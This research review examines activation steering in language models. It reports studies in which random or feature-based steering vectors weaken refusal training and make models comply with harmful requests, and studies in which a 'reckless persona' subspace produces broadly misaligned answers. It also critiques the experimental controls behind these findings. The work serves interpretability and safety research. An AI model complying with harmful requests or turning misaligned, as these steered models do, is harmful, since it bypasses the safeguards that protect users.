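Some behaviours appear even when the added direction is random. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered chat models with 1,000 random directions while giving them 100 harmful requests. They measured the dose as the vector's length relative to the average activation. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. Qwen2.5 7B complied 3.8% of the time at a dose of 0.5, and Llama 3.1 8B 4.6% of the time at 0.75. At 0.75, Llama lost less than 1% of its accuracy on a general knowledge test, so it was still working well.

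The curves differed between models. On a request for bomb-making instructions, Falcon3 7B's compliance peaked at 3% at a dose of 0.75, then fell as its text became incoherent. Llama's compliance reached 18% at a dose of 2, the strongest tested.

Steering along meaningful directions also made models comply with harmful requests. Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, and 817 of them led it to comply with at least one harmful request. The most effective features included those for modal verbs and brand identity. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering towards "self-awareness" raised harmful compliance from 4% to 42%. The results for modal verbs suggest that many kinds of steering weaken refusal, so this increase does not necessarily mean that self-aware models are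 disposed to ignore their training.

These results may reveal a disposition to answer that refusal training had masked, since random vectors can't supply bomb-making instructions. But the results don't show that this disposition is related to the concept in the steering vector.

### Many vectors, one curve

Braun and colleagues found that steering vectors pointing in very different directions can work about equally well. To see why, suppose the log-odds of a behaviour depend on a weighted sum of the activations, with weights *w*. Steering with a vector *v* at strength *α* then changes the log-odds by *α*(*w*·*v*), so any two vectors with the same *w*·*v* have identical curves. If *w* is (1, 0), for example, the vectors (1, 0), (1, 3) and (1, −3) all have the same effect. In a model with 5,120 activations per layer, vectors can differ in 5,119 dimensions without changing the curve, at least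 until they grow long enough to disrupt other processing.

According to *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), earlier researchers found several mutually orthogonal directions that control refusal. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) used different methods to build two vectors for a misaligned persona. The vectors overlapped only modestly, but both made a model broadly misaligned.

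### A direction fixed before fine-tuning

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether such a direction exists before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues had found OpenAI's persona features by looking at models that were already misaligned. Nadaf instead extracted a set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and saved them before starting the fine-tuning experiments.

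The model first wrote an answer under a neutral instruction. It then processed the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the author as "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after one describing a careful, helpful writer. Only the description of the author changed, so the difference in activations came from that description. Nadaf repeated this with 12 prompts each in medicine, finance, sport and code, and summarised the differences in each subject with four directions. Together, such directions span a subspace.

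The four subspaces overlapped by 51% on average, compared with 0.08% for random ones. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 80%, because formal writing is similar in any subject. But about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the one for style, so the persona involved more than writing style.

Nadaf then added the leading persona direction to the untouched model at layers 18, 24 and 30. A dose of 0.30 adds a vector 30% as long as the typical activation at each of those layers. Another model judged 700 answers at each dose.

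| Dose | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, persona direction | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% | 19.8% | 45.4% |
| Misaligned answers, random direction | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For comparison, fine-tuning on bad financial advice produced 27.7%. At least 98% of the steered answers in the table were coherent. At a dose of 0.50, only 4.7% of answers passed the coherence filter under the persona direction, compared with 87% under the random one, so the persona vector disrupted the model more than a random vector of the same length.

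The steep rise doesn't require a switch inside the model, because the log-odds rise roughly linearly between doses of 0.20 and 0.30, by 1.4 in one step and 1.2 in the next. If that trend continued back to a dose of zero, the unsteered model would give about one misaligned answer in 3,000, too few to show up in the 400 unsteered answers that Nadaf checked. This estimate is rough because the average combines questions with different curves, and the rate at 0.15 suggests that the true figure is lower.

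The experiment shows that the model already represents reckless authors and that this representation can control its answers. It doesn't show that the model itself tends to be reckless. A model needs a representation like this to follow a story about a villain, and injecting it may have much the same effect as telling the model to write like a villain.

### Removing the direction during training

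Nadaf also tested whether fine-tuning depends on the persona subspace. Throughout fine-tuning on bad financial advice, Nadaf removed the part of each activation *h* that lay in the subspace at the same three layers, then tested the model without the removal. The removal replaces *h* with *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*, where the columns of the matrix *Q* are the subspace's directions at that layer, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

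Removing the persona subspace cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0% of 2,100 answers, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. The persona removal also worked for bad advice about extreme sports, and it still worked after Nadaf took out the subspace's overlap with the direction for the model's usual assistant character.

However, the removal also cut reckless financial advice from 90% of the model's answers about finance to none. A model that hasn't learned to give bad financial advice has nothing to generalise, so the experiment can't show whether the subspace connects that advice to broader misbehaviour or is simply necessary for learning to give it.

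The model may also have learned the bad advice in a form that works only while the removal is on, much as Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that appeared only with a code template. Testing the trained model with the removal still on would check this, but Nadaf does not report such a test.

The random control is weaker than it looks. A random four-dimensional subspace contains on average only 0.08% of an activation's squared length, so removing it takes away almost nothing, while removing the persona subspace takes away more of what the model uses. A fairer control would remove directions that are as active as the persona subspace but unrelated to recklessness.

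When Nadaf removed the subspace from an already misaligned model as it generated answers, misalignment fell by only 36%, from 27.9% to 17.7%. Removing a random subspace had no such effect. The remaining misalignment may come from other directions, or the removal may be too weak, since layers after each removal can write the persona back into the residual stream. All these results come from one model with 14 billion parameters, although Nadaf notes that Drake and Eberstadt reduced misalignment with the same kind of removal at two other sizes.

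### Can the onset dose distinguish removal from suppression?

An edit that makes a model behave well may have removed a disposition or only suppressed it. Nadaf proposes steering the edited model to find out which. If the disposition is gone, bringing the behaviour back should take a larger dose, and the response should rise more slowly as the dose increases. If it is only suppressed, the behaviour should return at the usual dose.

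Nadaf tried this on the original model, before any fine-tuning. The edit removed the persona subspace from the outputs of six weight matrices. Nadaf measured the response as the log-probability margin of a prepared misaligned answer over an aligned one, averaged over 75 questions. The onset dose was the smallest tested dose at which this margin exceeded its own unsteered value by 4 natural-log units.

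The onset dose was 0.15 both with and without the edit, and the margin rose 21% faster in the edited model. A random vector never reached the onset criterion. Nadaf re-extracted the persona directions from the edited model and found that about 97% of them lay inside the subspace the edit was supposed to clear. Nadaf concluded that the edit had suppressed the disposition without removing it.

This definition of onset ignores changes in the starting point. Suppose the log-odds rise by 2 per unit of dose in two models, one starting at −4 and the other at −8. A dose of 2 raises both by 4, so they have the same onset dose. But the model that started at −4 shows the behaviour half the time at that dose, while the other does so only at a dose of 4. The test would miss an edit that made the behaviour much rarer without changing the slope. Nadaf measured from each model's starting point because no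 model came to prefer the misaligned answers at doses where its output stayed coherent.

The steering also bypasses the edit, which only stops six matrices from writing along the persona directions. The experimenter adds those directions to the activations directly, and later layers can still respond to them. We would expect much the same onset dose even if the edit had stopped the model from activating the persona without steering. The repeated extraction is better evidence that the edit failed, because it shows that other parts of the model still produce the directions when the prompt describes a reckless author.

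The tested doses were also 0.075 apart, so a small shift in onset could go unnoticed. Nadaf measured margins in an ordinary model, so the test doesn't show how a misaligned model would answer after such an edit. A stronger test would start with a misaligned model and compare the doses at which its answers reach a fixed rate of misbehaviour.

### Steering away from a persona can backfire

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, difference-of-means directions for character traits. If such a vector drives a trait, a model that fine-tuning moves further along it should acquire more of the trait.

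Drake and Eberstadt found that results from two persona vectors matched only partly. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, using either low-rank adapters or full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. The adapters produced 3.4% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning 0.3%. Measured with one vector, the adapters moved the chat model's activations towards the persona and full fine-tuning moved them away. Measured with the other, which was built independently, both methods moved them away, full fine-tuning further. On both vectors, the more misaligned model was therefore the closer of the two to the persona.

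The same researchers also steered models away from the persona while fully fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. This raised the share of misaligned answers from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model, over three training runs at each size. Steering with random vectors left misalignment at or below its usual level.

As Nadaf describes their explanation, training compensates for the steering. Suppose that fitting the bad answers requires a value of 5 along the persona direction and the model starts at 0. If researchers subtract 3 throughout training, the weights must learn to add 8, and the model is left at 8 once the steering stops. If researchers add 5 instead, the weights don't need to add anything, and the model stays at 0. This fits another of Drake and Eberstadt's results, that steering towards the persona during training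 did not make the model misaligned afterwards. Chen and colleagues use the same idea when they steer towards an unwanted trait during fine-tuning to keep the model from acquiring it.

Nadaf's removal instead holds the value at zero whatever the weights do, so training can't reduce the loss by raising it. The model may still learn to represent the trait along other directions. Nadaf reports that this happened when Chen and colleagues penalised a trait's direction during fine-tuning.

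A steering dose during training can thus have the opposite effect from the same dose during use. The comparison with random vectors suggests that the persona direction matters for learning bad advice, but a change in misbehaviour after such training doesn't show how strong the disposition was beforehand.

### Controls for a convincing study

A study can avoid many of these problems by starting with a behaviour that the model sometimes shows without steering. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave Llama-3.3-70B mildly objectionable requests, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The unsteered model responded to 42 of 100 requests by asking for clarification instead of answering.

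A probe that used the activations just before the first word of each answer predicted with 87% accuracy whether the model would do this. This figure gives equal weight to both outcomes, so chance is 50%. A probe that used activations from a much smaller model, which had not written the answers, was 72% accurate. Part of the accuracy therefore comes from how ambiguous the request is, which any competent model might represent.

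Jalal-Kamali then built a difference-of-means vector from half of the requests and used it on the other half:

| Steering strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for clarification | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

Removing the direction at all 80 layers reduced clarification requests from 42% to 18%. With the two halves exchanged, they fell from 46% to 10%. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction even when it isn't being steered, because the direction predicts an ordinary behaviour and removing it makes that behaviour rarer.

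However, the study did not steer with a random vector. That would have been a harder test than removing a random direction, because a random direction contains little of the activation. A study should also use many random vectors. Nadaf used a single random draw, which could easily miss the kind of effect that Korznikov and colleagues found by averaging across 1,000 draws.

Fine-tuning experiments also need a comparison model trained on harmless data matched in amount and variety. Nadaf trained one model on bad data and another on harmless data, each covering four subjects. The judge rated 26.9% of answers as misaligned after the bad data and 1.0% after the harmless data. But the log-probability of prepared misaligned answers rose almost as much after the harmless data (115 units) as after the bad data (128 units). Without the comparison, a researcher using only log-probabilities would have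 attributed the increase to the harmful content, when it was mostly due to fine-tuning in general.

Doses also need comparable units, and Jeong's results showed that scaling the vector to the size of the activations isn't enough. Jalal-Kamali's strongest steering vector was about as long as the typical activation and left the text fluent, while Nadaf's model broke down at half that relative length, with the vector added at three layers instead of one. Comparing the vector's length with the natural variation along the same direction would be more informative. A dose of 0.30 times the typical activation length is three standard deviations if the standard deviation in that direction is 10% of that length, but thirty if it is 1%, in which case the model has probably never been in such a state.

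Researchers should therefore check whether the steered activations also occur without steering. Before the main experiment, Nadaf confirmed that for at least one persona direction, activations on ordinary prompts typically had a component along that direction at least 5% as long as the activation. But the check did not distinguish components pointing towards recklessness from those pointing away from it, and misaligned answers became common only at doses of 20% or more. To connect the injected persona to the model's own behaviour, researchers could find prompts that reach such levels without steering and test whether the model misbehaves on them.
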